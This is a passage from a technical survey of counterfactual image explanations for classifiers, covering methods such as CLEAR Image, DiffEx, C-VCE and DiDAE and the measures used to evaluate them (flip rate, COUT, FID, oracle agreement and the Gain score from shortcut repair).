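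In a published example, $\beta_0$ is −4.9, so an image made up entirely of healthy regions has a probability of disease of about 0.01. Region 9 has a coefficient of 11.7, so restoring only that region gives −4.9 + 11.7 = 6.8, a probability of about 0.999. Restoring only region 11 also takes the probability above 0.99, so either region alone is enough for the diagnosis. Starting from the original image, the method had to replace four regions, including both of these, to change the classification to "healthy".

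White and colleagues also check the regression against the classifier. For the image with those four regions replaced, the regression predicts a 0.08 probability of disease, and the classifier gives 0.09. This small error suggests that the coefficients describe the classifier well near its decision boundary.

This procedure also makes it safer to use a GAN that was trained without the target classifier. Such a GAN may change regions that have no effect on the classifier, as CycleGAN does, but those regions should get coefficients near zero. White and colleagues found that some of the regions where the two images differed mattered much more than others.

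On X-rays showing fluid around the lungs, CLEAR Image matched a hospital doctor's markings 27% better on average than methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, as measured by a score introduced in the paper. But the doctor marked where the fluid was, and the classifier may have been using something else.

Regions are also crude attributes. Hair colour and hair length occupy the same pixels, so swapping regions can't separate them. If the heart is smaller in the healthy version, replacing half of it leaves a broken outline, and the classifier may respond to that break.

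### Necessity and sufficiency

*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* weighs attributes with two probabilities from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Let A be 1 if an image has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the classifier's answer. Writing $Y_{A\leftarrow 0}$ for the answer after an edit removes the attribute, and $Y_{A\leftarrow 1}$ for the answer after an edit adds it, the two probabilities are

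$$\text{NEC}=P\big(Y_{A\leftarrow 0}=a\mid A=1,\,Y=b\big),\qquad \text{SUF}=P\big(Y_{A\leftarrow 1}=b\mid A=0,\,Y=a\big).$$

Among images classified as b that have the attribute, necessity is the share that change to a when the attribute is removed. Among images classified as a that lack the attribute, sufficiency is the share that change to b when it is added.

An example with invented counts shows why both are useful. Suppose we have 200 butterfly photographs and are studying one attribute, a line across the hind wing. In 60 photographs the butterfly has the line and sits on willow leaves, 20 have only the line, 20 have only the leaves, and 100 have neither. One classifier answers "viceroy" if it finds the line or the leaves, and a second does so only if it finds both.

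| | Line or leaves | Line and leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled viceroy, with a line | 80 | 60 |
| Change to monarch when the line is removed | 20 | 60 |
| Necessity of the line | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Labelled monarch, without a line | 100 | 120 |
| Change to viceroy when the line is added | 100 | 20 |
| Sufficiency of the line | 1.00 | 0.17 |

For the first classifier, the line is always sufficient but rarely necessary, because most butterflies with a line also sit on willow leaves, so the output is again overdetermined. The second classifier never outputs "viceroy" without a line, so the line is always necessary, but it is rarely sufficient. Someone who only added lines to monarchs would wrongly conclude that the line hardly affects the second classifier's output.

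These figures assume that the edits change only the line. If the generator also drew willow leaves whenever it added a line, the second classifier would relabel all 120 monarchs as viceroys, and the sufficiency of the line would rise from 0.17 to 1.

That concern applies to the published experiment, which explained a classifier that sorts faces into attractive and not attractive. It used 200 portraits generated by StyleGAN2 and six attributes: blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness. The small network described earlier edited each portrait by shifting its latent code. Adding makeup or making the face younger was the most effective way to change "not attractive" to "attractive", and adding baldness or a moustache was the most likely to undo an "attractive" label.

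The scores are calculated as if the six attributes were independent, but moustaches and maleness clearly aren't. The paper shows that changing one attribute often changes others, and acknowledges that the method does not separate their effects well. Some of the weight the method gives to moustaches may therefore be due to maleness.

In a simpler test, the method explained a logistic regression whose coefficients were known. The attributes with large coefficients also had large scores, in the expected directions. So the scores can rank strong attributes correctly, but a ranking can be right even if each score includes part of another attribute's effect.

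### Finding attributes with diffusion models

StylEx needs a new GAN for each classifier, and a person has to look at each attribute and name it. Several later methods, including two that are both called DiffEx, use diffusion models instead. They differ mainly in where their attributes come from.

#### A list from a language model

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, show GPT-4 a few images of the kind being classified and ask it for a hierarchy of attributes. For faces, "mouth features" might include "beard", which includes "goatee". An existing editor based on Stable Diffusion then adds each attribute to a set of photographs. The attribute's score is the target classifier's average output on the edited images.

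Scoring hundreds of attributes and all their combinations would take too long, so one version of DiffEx uses a beam search. It scores the broad groups, keeps the best few, adds their subtypes, and continues only with those that score higher than the group they came from. Because the search skips the subtypes of low-scoring groups, it could miss a strong subtype grouped with weak ones.

This method needs no training, and its attributes already have names. It took 16.7 minutes for 200 attributes, compared with 30.3 minutes for StylEx. It also handles differences between whole scenes, such as modern and traditional architecture.

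However, GPT-4 writes the list without access to the classifier, so it would be unlikely to suggest the grey square that Feghahati and colleagues put in the corner of every 8, or the grain of one hospital's scanner. Some entries also restate the classifier's answer. In the supplement to *Explaining in Diffusion*, the ten best attributes for a plant-health classifier include "leaf disease", and those for a retinal-disease classifier include "glaucoma". Luss and colleagues left smiles out of their own list to avoid this.

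A low score is ambiguous too, because the editor may have failed to make the change. In the supplement, it fails to add a mole, a nose ring or bigger earlobes.

One result suggests that the method can find flaws worth fixing. An age classifier was right for only 68% of people with bangs. After the researchers added 100 edited portraits with bangs to its training data, it was right for 96%. That fits the idea that bangs had caused errors, although 100 real photographs of people with bangs might have helped as much.

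#### Directions learned from cell images

A ready-made list of attributes is less useful for microscope images, because biologists often want to discover what a treatment does to cells. *DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) adapts StylEx to diffusion. It trains a diffusion autoencoder that receives the classifier's output along with the latent code, and it uses StylEx's classifier loss.

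The method then trains several small networks to shift latent codes in different ways. Training rewards a network when its shifts have similar effects on different images, and when those effects differ from those of the other networks. This step doesn't use the classifier, so many of the resulting shifts don't affect its answer. A ranking procedure much like AttFind selects the ones that do.

On breast-cancer cells treated with a toxic compound, the method found three ways to make untreated cells look treated. One removed nearly all the cells, another removed the cytoplasm but kept several nuclei, and the third drew the nuclei together and dimmed the red stain. In a second dataset, the treatment scatters the Golgi apparatus, a cell structure, and every direction showed this scattering. Bourou and colleagues suggest this may be because the images had only two colour channels. Another possibility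 is that the classifier uses only one difference, in which case training the networks to differ can't produce a second one.

They report that Sobieski and Biecek's single-photograph method produced no meaningful images of cells. On faces, it changed the classifier's output more than their own method did, but it altered several attributes at once, while theirs mainly shortened the hair. Learning directions from many images seems to help when the images vary a lot, though the comparison rests on a few examples and on measures of image quality.

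#### Concepts built into the generator

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents C-VCE, which places a concept bottleneck inside the denoising network. Each number in this layer stands for one labelled concept, such as "smiling", and the user can switch a concept on or off. C-VCE then amplifies the difference between the noise predicted with the new concepts and with the original ones, much as TIME does with its two classes. A gradient-based mask confines the change to the relevant part of the image, and the method pulls the rest back to the original.

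When adding smiles to CelebA portraits, C-VCE changed the classifier's decision on 97.9% of them, compared with 99.8% for a latent-space version of DVCE. C-VCE changed the pixels about 31% less on average, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images, compared with 3.8% for the DVCE version.

A harder test was to add beards to women without changing their gender. The DVCE version succeeded for 74.8% of the portraits and C-VCE for 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues count this in favour of C-VCE, because bearded women are very rare in CelebA and the DVCE version's pictures had visible artefacts. Avoiding rare combinations makes sense for image editing, but it is a drawback when explaining a classifier. Testing whether a gender classifier relies on beards requires varying the beard and keeping everything else the same, and C-VCE prevents this because beards and gender are so strongly correlated.

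C-VCE also learns its concepts from dataset labels, so one still has to run the target classifier to see whether a concept matters to it.

### Moving along one dictionary direction at a time

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, combine several of these ideas in a method called DiDAE. It encodes an image with a large pretrained network such as CLIP, which stays fixed, and trains a diffusion model to turn the resulting embedding z back into an image. A dictionary of directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$ describes each embedding as the average embedding $\bar z$ plus a certain amount of each direction:

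$$z\approx\bar z+\sum_k c_k v_k$$

An edit changes one coefficient, $c_k$, to a new value, $c'_k$:

$$z'=z+(c'_k-c_k)\,v_k$$

The diffusion model then generates an image from z′, reusing the noise from the inversion of the original photograph. The coefficient's new value is its highest or lowest in a set of validation images. A linear imitation of the target classifier determines which of the two moves the image towards the other class. An earlier version, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, calculated the step that would exactly reverse the imitation's score, however long that step was. The new rule keeps each coefficient within the range seen in real images, although the combination of coefficients may still be unusual.

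DiDAE can use three kinds of dictionary:

- **Orthogonal Procrustes** uses labels. It finds directions at right angles to one another whose coefficients match labelled attributes, such as "blond" and "male", as closely as possible.
- **Singular value decomposition** needs no labels and finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. On synthetic images of a square, it separated the brightness of the square from that of the background, but it mixed horizontal and vertical position.
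- **A sparse autoencoder** learns more directions than the embedding has dimensions, but uses only a few for any one image. On pictures that each contained several three-digit numbers, switching off one coefficient removed one number and left the others intact.

#### The argument against a single direction

The shortest path to a linear boundary changes every attribute the classifier responds to. Suppose its score for "blond" over "dark-haired" is 2 × hair + gender cue − 2, so it partly relies on gender as a shortcut. From a portrait at (0, 0), with hair as the first coordinate and the gender cue as the second, the shortest path reaches the boundary at (0.8, 0.4), where the portrait has lighter hair and a more feminine face. This shows the viewer that the classifier uses both attributes, but not whether changing either one would have been enough. Changing the hair alone reaches the boundary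 at (1, 0), and changing the gender cue alone reaches it at (0, 2). If the gender cue never goes above 1.5 in real portraits, no realistic change to it alone can flip this decision.

Bender and colleagues direct this argument at diffusion autoencoders with a linear classifier and at TIME, LeapFactual, and Sobieski and Biecek's method, which they describe as producing one direction per classifier. This description is too broad, because TIME and LeapFactual compute a new change for each image, and Sobieski and Biecek's h-directions provide several alternatives. However, none of these methods is designed to limit each change to a single attribute.

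#### Speed

DiDAE needs no gradients when it edits an image, and it can reuse one inversion for every direction. On one graphics processor, it made 47.8 contrast images a second for the synthetic squares, 14.3 for portraits and 0.35 for tissue slides. SCE, the slowest gradient-based method, made about 0.02 a second in all three cases. DiDAE was about 2,400 times as fast as SCE on the squares but only 17 times as fast on the tissue slides. FastDiME was slightly faster than DiDAE on the tissue slides, at 0.43 images a second. These figures exclude the time needed to train the diffusion model, which the other methods in the comparison also need.

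#### Ranking directions and the freight cars

A public sparse autoencoder for CLIP has 6,144 directions, far too many to inspect one by one. The usual way to learn what a direction means is to look at the images with the highest coefficients, but this doesn't show whether a particular classifier uses it. DiDAE ranks the directions by experiment:

1. Fit a linear imitation of the target classifier to the coefficients with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The directions with nonzero weights are the candidates.
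2. For each image and candidate, check whether the edit would flip the imitation. If so, generate the edited image.
3. Run the real classifier on that image, and encode the image again to check that the intended coefficient moved in the right direction.
4. Rank the directions by the number of edits that pass both checks.

The checks on real images make a large difference. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" flipped the imitation 309 times, the second-highest count, but only four of those edits passed. A direction for jets of water flipped it 444 times, and 92 of those edits passed, the most of any direction. Bender and colleagues had planted this shortcut by training the classifier only on photographs of fireboats with a jet and lifeboats without one. They had used the same direction to select the photographs, so the dictionary was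 certain to contain it.

The freight-car experiment used unaltered ImageNet photographs. The classifier separated freight cars from passenger cars, using a linear layer on top of a different pretrained network, DINOv3. The direction that responded most strongly to these photographs represented trains in general, so it did not help explain the choice between the two classes. In DiDAE's ranking, the top direction changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate difference. The second, with 40 successful flips, corresponded to railway tracks, and the third to graffiti. Earlier researchers had reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but not tracks.

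The edited images also showed that the "tracks" direction represented a view straight down a receding railway line, often with no car in it. The classifier labelled these empty tracks "freight car".

To correct this, Bender and colleagues added images edited along the "tracks" direction to the training data, gave them the labels of the original photographs, and trained the classifier further. Its average accuracy over four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence of a repair, because the test set had only 45 cars with tracks, 28 freight and 17 passenger, and the classifier had misclassified one of each. Correcting the one freight car alone would raise the average by about 0.9 percentage points.

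The finding that the classifier responds to tracks is stronger because it is based on 40 flips, but those edits often redrew the whole scene instead of adding or removing rails. DiDAE checks that the "tracks" coefficient moved but doesn't check that the rest of the picture stayed the same. Measuring the effect of the rails alone would require pasting tracks under a passenger car and changing nothing else, much as Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted a person next to a husky.

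## Testing contrast images with other models

DiDAE's ranking counts an edit only if it changes both the real classifier's answer and the intended coefficient. Few papers check each image this way, and most report averages of several automatic measures over hundreds or thousands of contrast images. A method can score well on many of these measures with images that explain nothing, so it matters what each measure responds to.

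### Flip rate and COUT

The flip rate is the share of N contrast images that the target classifier f assigns to the contrast class:

$$\text{FR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x'_i)=b_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The formula doesn't depend on what the image looks like, so adversarial changes easily count as successes. Chowdhury and colleagues ran PGD, a standard adversarial attack that uses the classifier's gradient to change the pixels. Its flip rate was 100% on digits and clothes and 99% on blood cells.

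Some papers count any new label as a success. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes the measure as the share of images assigned to the target class, but the printed formula counts every change of label. By that formula, a 4 meant to become a 9 would count as a success even if the classifier labelled it 7.

COUT (counterfactual transition), which Khorram and Li introduced, also takes into account how much of the change the classifier needs. It copies pixels from the contrast image into the original in T steps, starting with the pixels that changed most, and records the probabilities of a and b after each step. As Farid and colleagues write it, the score is the area under the curve for b minus the area under the curve for a:

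$$\text{COUT}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\frac{p_t(b)+p_{t+1}(b)}{2}-\frac{p_t(a)+p_{t+1}(a)}{2}\right]$$

COUT lies between −1 and 1. If the classifier switches abruptly from certainty about a to certainty about b after a share q of the steps, COUT is about 1 − 2q, which is 0.8 if the switch comes after a tenth of the steps and −0.6 if it comes after four fifths.

COUT is therefore higher when the changes are concentrated in a few pixels. Such an adversarial change would score close to 1, while zebra stripes, which have to cover a whole horse, would score much lower. Weng and colleagues found that ACE had a better COUT than their own FastDiME. They explain that ACE only needs to cross the decision boundary, whereas FastDiME keeps raising the probability of b and produces stronger smiles.

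### Measures of distance

Pixel distance is usually the average absolute difference between the original and the contrast image. Hvilshøj and colleagues show a handwritten 7 with two contrast images for the class 9. One looks like a 9, and the other still looks like a 7 but has a pixel distance about ten times smaller.

LPIPS compares the features $\phi_l$ that a pretrained network computes for the two images at several layers l:

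$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\phi_l(x)_{hw}-\phi_l(x')_{hw}\big)\big\|^2$$

$H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the feature grid, and $w_l$ weights the features. LPIPS matches human judgments of similarity more closely than pixel distance does.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* introduced $S^3$, the cosine similarity between SimSiam's encodings of the original image and the contrast image. SimSiam is a network that learned from unlabelled photographs. The paper introduced this measure because the usual check tests whether a face-recognition network still matches the person, which works only on faces. That check also gives only a yes-or-no answer, which is too coarse for small edits.

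An unchanged image gets the best possible score on all these measures. So they can help to choose between two methods that both produce meaningful changes, but they can't show that a change is meaningful.

### FID and split FID

FID summarises the features of the original photographs by their mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$, does the same for the contrast images, and compares the two:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\,(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

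A method that returns every photograph unchanged gets an FID of zero. Split FID (sFID) reduces this advantage by dividing the photographs into two halves, making contrast images from one half, comparing them with the other half, and averaging ten such runs. For smiles on CelebA, *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* reports an FID for DiME 2.5 times as high as ACE's, but an sFID only 1.2 times as high.

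Split FID removes the advantage of matching one particular photograph, but a method that leaves photographs unchanged still scores well, because unchanged photographs from one half would differ from the other half only as much as two sets of real photographs normally do.

Chowdhury and colleagues' results on digits show how misleading these scores can be. The second row is for the search from *Explanations based on the Missing*.

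| Method | Flip rate | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 2% | 0.15 | 1.96 |
| Pertinent negatives | 3% | 0.06 | 2.71 |
| Mirror-CFE, first flip | 100% | 0.17 | 3.25 |
| C3LT | 100% | 0.25 | 8.95 |
| PGD attack | 100% | 0.31 | 15.62 |
| ExplainGAN | 100% | 0.31 | 26.22 |

The two methods that almost never succeeded have the best scores for both closeness and realism. This is more likely because their images barely changed than because the changes were adversarial, as Chowdhury and colleagues suspect. An adversarial change would have flipped the classifier's decision. The noisy digits from PGD also got a better FID score for realism than ExplainGAN's.

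FID also doesn't account for which contrast image belongs to which photograph. Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that a generator could therefore ignore its input and still score well by producing realistic pictures.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the method and dataset are the same. For DiME on CelebA's smile attribute, *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* reports an FID of 3.17 and a COUT of 0.53, while *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 12.3 and −0.05. FID tends to rise when there are fewer images, which may explain part of the gap in FID, but sample size wouldn't turn a clearly positive COUT negative. The second paper's flip rates on ImageNet are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 test images per pair of classes. FID is very unreliable with so few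 images.

### Checking with a second network

Adversarial changes exploit the details of one network's weights, so a different network should be harder to fool. Hvilshøj and colleagues therefore train an oracle classifier o and count how often it agrees with the target classifier:

$$\text{Oracle}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x'_i)=o(x'_i)\big]$$

One test used portraits, with makeup added or removed. The most realistic images came from an invertible network, which serves as both classifier and generator, and the oracle gave the same label as the classifier to 90% of them. The figure was only 33% for images from a search guided by an autoencoder, but 83% for images from a plain search over pixels, even though these looked unrealistic and had twice the FID of the invertible network's images. Adversarial changes that fool one network often fool another, so an oracle does not catch all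 of them.

The percentage also depends heavily on the oracle. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same digits again after retraining the evaluation networks with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 instead of −0.5 to 0.5. Agreement on the pixel search fell from 73% to 48%. The invertible network still came first, so an oracle can rank methods within one experiment, but its percentages aren't comparable across experiments.

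Bender and colleagues train a second network, starting from different random weights, to imitate the target classifier. Their non-adversarial rate (NA) is the share of successful flips of the target classifier that also flip the imitation. The non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR) is the share of all photographs for which the most confident attempt flips both networks. For example, if there is one attempt for each of 100 photographs, and 80 flip the target classifier and 60 of those also flip the imitation, NA is 75% and NAFR is 60%.

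Denoised validity, the blur test that Chowdhury and colleagues used on the translators, doesn't need a second network. It catches fine noise, but some adversarial changes are coarser. After blurring, 74% of the digit images made by PGD, an ordinary adversarial attack, were still in the contrast class, as were 88% of its clothing images and 99% of its blood cell images. No other method did better on the blood cells.

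### When the oracle and the target disagree

Suppose the target classifier relies on willow leaves to recognise viceroys, and a contrast image shows the monarch on different leaves. That image is a faithful explanation. Whether a second network agrees with the new label depends on how it was trained:

| Change to the monarch photograph | Target classifier | Imitation of the target | Oracle, same training photographs | Oracle, varied foliage |
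|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different leaves | Viceroy | Viceroy | Probably viceroy | Monarch |
| Adversarial noise | Viceroy | Usually monarch | Usually monarch | Usually monarch |

An oracle trained on the same photographs has probably learned the same shortcut. Its agreement suggests that the change isn't noise, but doesn't show whether leaves are a sensible basis for the decision. An oracle trained on photographs with varied foliage correctly labels the butterfly a monarch, so the faithful explanation gets the same score as adversarial noise. An oracle trained to imitate the target is the best choice for filtering out noise, because it should respond to the leaves whenever the target does.

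Hvilshøj and colleagues propose the Label Variation Score, a more informative version of the oracle. They train a separate oracle for each labelled attribute and measure how far each oracle's prediction shifts between the photograph and the contrast image. Adding makeup should shift the prediction for lipstick, but if it also shifts the prediction for smiling, something else has changed. The score can't detect changes in attributes that nobody has labelled.

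### Tests with a known answer

The surest way to judge an explanation is to test it on a case where we already know what it should show. Feghahati and colleagues did this by adding a grey square to pictures of 8s.

In FakeMNIST, each handwritten digit has a random label, which is marked in a strip of ten pixels in the top left corner. The digit carries no information about the label, so a correct contrast image changes only the strip. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that the invertible network changed only the strip, while the two search methods also changed the digit. The searches could still be faithful, because they were explaining a different classifier, which may have reacted to noise in the digit.

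*Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Velazquez et al., 2023) compares methods on synthetic images whose labelled attributes describe them completely. This avoids subjective labels such as "attractive" and ensures that the labels cover every possible change to an image.

A planted shortcut shows what a correct explanation should reveal only if the classifier actually learned it. Bender and colleagues account for this with a measure called unbiasedness. They take images in which the real feature and the shortcut point to different classes, and find which of the two the classifier follows more often. They then divide the share of contrast images that change this dominant feature at least as much as the other by the share of conflicting images on which the classifier follows it. The score is this ratio or its inverse, whichever is smaller. If the classifier follows the background in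 80% of the conflicting images and 60% of the contrast images mainly change the background, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If every contrast image mainly changes the background, the ratio is 1/0.8, so the score is its inverse, 0.8. It stays below 1 because the explanations leave out the feature that decides the remaining cases.

These tests can show that a method fails, but passing them is weaker evidence that it works. A grey square is easy to draw and recognise, so a method that finds it may still miss a subtler cue, such as the grain of a particular camera.

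### Repairing the classifier

Another approach is to test whether the contrast images are useful for fixing the classifier. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) works as follows:

1. Make contrast images for the training images. Discard those that don't flip the classifier or that look too unlike the training data.
2. Ask a teacher, either a person or an oracle without the shortcut, whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
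3. If it has, discard the image. If only something else has changed, add the image to the training data with its original label.
4. Train the classifier further on the enlarged dataset.

An image of a monarch on new leaves that the classifier now labels "viceroy" would go into the training data labeled "monarch." The oracle's disagreement with the classifier makes the image useful here, though it counted against the image under oracle agreement.

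Bender and colleagues measure the improvement by average group accuracy, A, which gives equal weight to every combination of class and shortcut. Gain is the share of the remaining error that the repair removes:

$$\text{Gain}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{1-A_{\text{before}}}$$

Raising A from 60% to 80% gives a Gain of 50%. For the fireboat classifier with the planted water jet, one round of CFKD raised A from 95.5% to 98.1%, a Gain of 58%. Accuracy rose more on images without a jet (from 93.4% to 98.1%), where one would expect the shortcut to mislead the classifier, than on images with one (from 98.8% to 99.3%).

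Gain only works for a classifier with a measurable fault. Before Bender and colleagues planted the water jet, the fireboat classifier was at least 99.6% accurate. That left almost nothing to repair, so even a perfectly correct explanation could have no Gain.

Gain also depends on the teacher and the classifier. On portraits, DiDAE's Gain was 32.7% when an oracle judged every image and 20.9% when a person gave one label to each direction. It rose to 70.6% when the classifier was a linear layer on the same CLIP features that DiDAE edits.

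### The benchmark of October 2026

Bender and colleagues compared six methods on three tasks with planted shortcuts. In the first, the class is the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the second, the class is blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In both tasks, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the training images. The third task is to detect tumours in tissue slides, and every training slide with a tumour came from a different hospital than the slides without one.

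Each method supplied 800 contrast images for training and 200 for validation. DAE is the diffusion autoencoder with a linear classifier. SCE, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), follows the classifier's gradients. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Squares: NAFR | NA | Gain | Portraits: NAFR | NA | Gain | Slides: NAFR | NA | Gain |
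|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6 | 95.4 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 63.3 | 12.5 |
| DiME | 8.0 | 32.7 | 69.1 | 19.5 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 49.5 | 53.2 | −3.9 |
| ACE | 1.2 | 58.4 | 38.8 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 7.1 | 19.0 | 33.6 | 7.4 |
| FastDiME | 6.9 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 13.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 15.3 |
| SCE | 92.1 | 93.4 | 90.6 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 23.4 | 43.0 | 78.9 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 81.9 | 84.3 | 77.0 | 58.9 | 82.7 | 35.5 | 58.3 | 61.7 | 35.0 |

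SCE had the highest Gain on the squares, and DiDAE had the highest on the portraits and slides. DiDAE's lead on the slides is uncertain, because its Gain varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run on them. DiME, ACE and SCE also had only one run on the portraits, since each run takes days.

The measures often disagree. DiME's NAFR on the squares was only 8%, yet its images removed 69% of the remaining error. Bender and colleagues note that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a simple classifier, so a high Gain doesn't mean that most of the explanations are good.

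DAE shows the opposite pattern on the portraits, where almost all its flips carried over to the imitation but its Gain was only 5%. Its single direction changes hair and gender together, and the teacher discards any image in which the hair has changed. Such an image adds nothing to Gain, even if it correctly shows that a classifier relies on both hair and gender. Gain therefore favours methods that change one attribute at a time, as DiDAE was built to do.

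SCE's 96.5% on the portraits probably overstates how well it works. Bender and colleagues published the results for 16 randomly chosen portraits, and many of SCE's flips came from masks and textures that don't belong on a face. These patterns also flipped the imitation's prediction. In the earlier SCE paper, removing the step that keeps images realistic lowered both NA and Gain, so the two sometimes change in the same direction.

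Two further measures use an oracle encoder, which scores each portrait for blondness and maleness. Diversity is one minus the cosine similarity between the changes in these scores for two contrast images of the same photograph. Sparsity is highest when only one of the scores changes. On portraits, DiDAE scored highest on both measures, with a diversity of 71.8% against 22.8% for SCE. But the encoder learned from the same labels as DiDAE's dictionary, which Bender and colleagues acknowledge favours their method.

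The same group developed SCE, DiDAE and the measures. The other methods ran with their published default settings, though DiME had already needed retuning when it was applied to a different set of portraits. The benchmark is good evidence that a method can have a high flip rate and still produce useless images, but weaker evidence about how the older methods would rank after tuning.

### Whether to keep FID and LPIPS

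Bender and colleagues leave out FID, LPIPS, pixel distance and face matching. They argue that FID is a measure for sets of images, whereas an explanation is a single image. They also think that scoring images by closeness to the original favors many faint changes spread over the picture, from which the viewer learns nothing, over the single clear change that makes an explanation readable.

Luu and colleagues and Weng and colleagues keep these measures, reporting both FID and sFID. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* argues that realism matters because, if an edit leaves a strange artefact, one can't tell whether the new object changed the classifier's answer or whether the picture had become unlike anything in the training data. Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting FID together with an oracle-based score. In their experiments, FID misjudged the digits but correctly separated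 realistic portraits from unrealistic ones.

FID might have helped catch SCE's masks and textures, which NA missed. Measures of closeness are also harder to replace than Bender and colleagues suggest. Suppose that for every picture of a dark-haired woman, a method returned a photograph of a different woman who was blonde. The classifier, the imitation and the oracle would all accept it. The oracle encoder would detect only the change in blondness, because it doesn't measure identity, pose or background. LPIPS would show that the whole picture was different.

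So the older measures are worth keeping as a way to catch failures, but small differences in them shouldn't decide which method explains better.

### Vision-language models as judges

Qiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, to rate contrast images. The prompt provides a set of originals and a set of contrast images, names the attribute that should change, and asks for ratings from 1 to 10 on four criteria:

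- **Validity:** whether the attribute has changed convincingly.
- **Sparsity:** whether irrelevant attributes and regions have stayed the same.
- **Proximity:** how close the images look to a person.
- **Realism:** whether the new image could belong to the original dataset.

The final score is the average of the four. CECAS, Qiao and colleagues' own method, builds on ACE and penalises changes to features it identifies as spurious.

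| Images | CECAS | ACE | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 8.24 | 8.14 | 7.49 |
| CelebA, age | 7.57 | 7.13 | 7.06 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 8.55 | 8.19 | 6.18 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 6.19 | 5.76 | 3.95 |
| Street scenes | 7.77 | 7.86 | 4.07 |
| Sorrel and zebra | 6.37 | 5.73 | – |
| Cougar and cheetah | 7.61 | 7.14 | – |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 7.63 | 6.93 | – |

CECAS scored highest on seven of the eight. Qiao and colleagues justify trusting these scores by citing the general abilities of vision-language models, without comparing the scores to human ratings. The prompts for gender also mistakenly name age as the attribute to change, though the published scores don't include gender.

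A more basic problem is that GPT-4o has no access to the target classifier, so "validity" means that a smile looks like a smile, whether or not the classifier's answer changed. On the CelebA-HQ smiles, ACE flipped the classifier's answer for 77.5% of the images and DiME for 90%, yet GPT-4o rated ACE two points higher. For age, ACE flipped 63% and DiME 95%, and ACE again scored higher. The ratings measure the quality of an image edit, so they would also penalise a contrast image that faithfully revealed a shortcut used by the classifier.

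CECAS has the same limitation. When Qiao and colleagues increased the penalty on spurious features, the flip rate fell, which they take as a sign that many flips had depended on shortcuts. The penalty removes those shortcuts from the images, although someone checking the classifier would want to see them.

### Separating the classifier, the data and the generator

A contrast image of a monarch might have a new line across the hind wing, different leaves and no dots on the head. Each change could come from the classifier, from differences between the two species in the training photographs, or from a generator error.

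The generator is the easiest to test, by asking it to change nothing. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) gives formulas for two such checks. Writing $F_{a\to b}$ for the whole procedure that turns an image of a into an image of b, they are

$$\text{Composition}=\|x-F_{a\to a}(x)\|_1,\qquad \text{Reversibility}=\|x-F_{b\to a}(F_{a\to b}(x))\|_1.$$

If the dots also disappear when the requested class is still "monarch", the generator lost them. This test, called composition, can miss errors. DiDAE stores the noise for every denoising step, so it reproduces the photograph exactly when nothing changes, and errors appear only during an edit. Testing reversibility, by editing the image to another class and back, can catch some of those errors. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) concludes that good scores on such checks are necessary but not sufficient.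 Another test is to replace the generator and keep the classifier, as Feghahati and colleagues did when an oval outline appeared around the faces in their images.

To test whether the leaves changed because the classifier relies on them, one can keep the generator and replace the classifier with one trained on varied foliage. If the leaves no longer change, the first classifier's reliance on them caused the change. Feghahati and colleagues ran an early test of this kind, using digit classifiers of graded accuracy. A classifier with random weights is a useful extreme case because it has learned nothing, so any meaningful change that still appears must have another source.

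The line is the hardest of the three to interpret, because it might appear for every accurate classifier, including those that don't use it. Adding only the line and measuring how far $s_a-s_b$ falls tests whether this classifier uses it. The line is best copied from a real viceroy, so that it isn't drawn using the classifier's gradient and a large fall is unlikely to come from an adversarial change. If the fall is very small, the line in the contrast image came from the data.

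## Testing contrast images with people

Automatic measures such as flip rate, FID and oracle score don't measure how people interpret a contrast image. Suppose a contrast image of a monarch has a new line across its wing and slightly darker leaves. A viewer might think the line changed the classifier's decision, think the leaves did, or notice no change at all, and the scores would be the same in each case. Researchers can only find out what viewers conclude by showing them the images and giving them a task with right and wrong answers.

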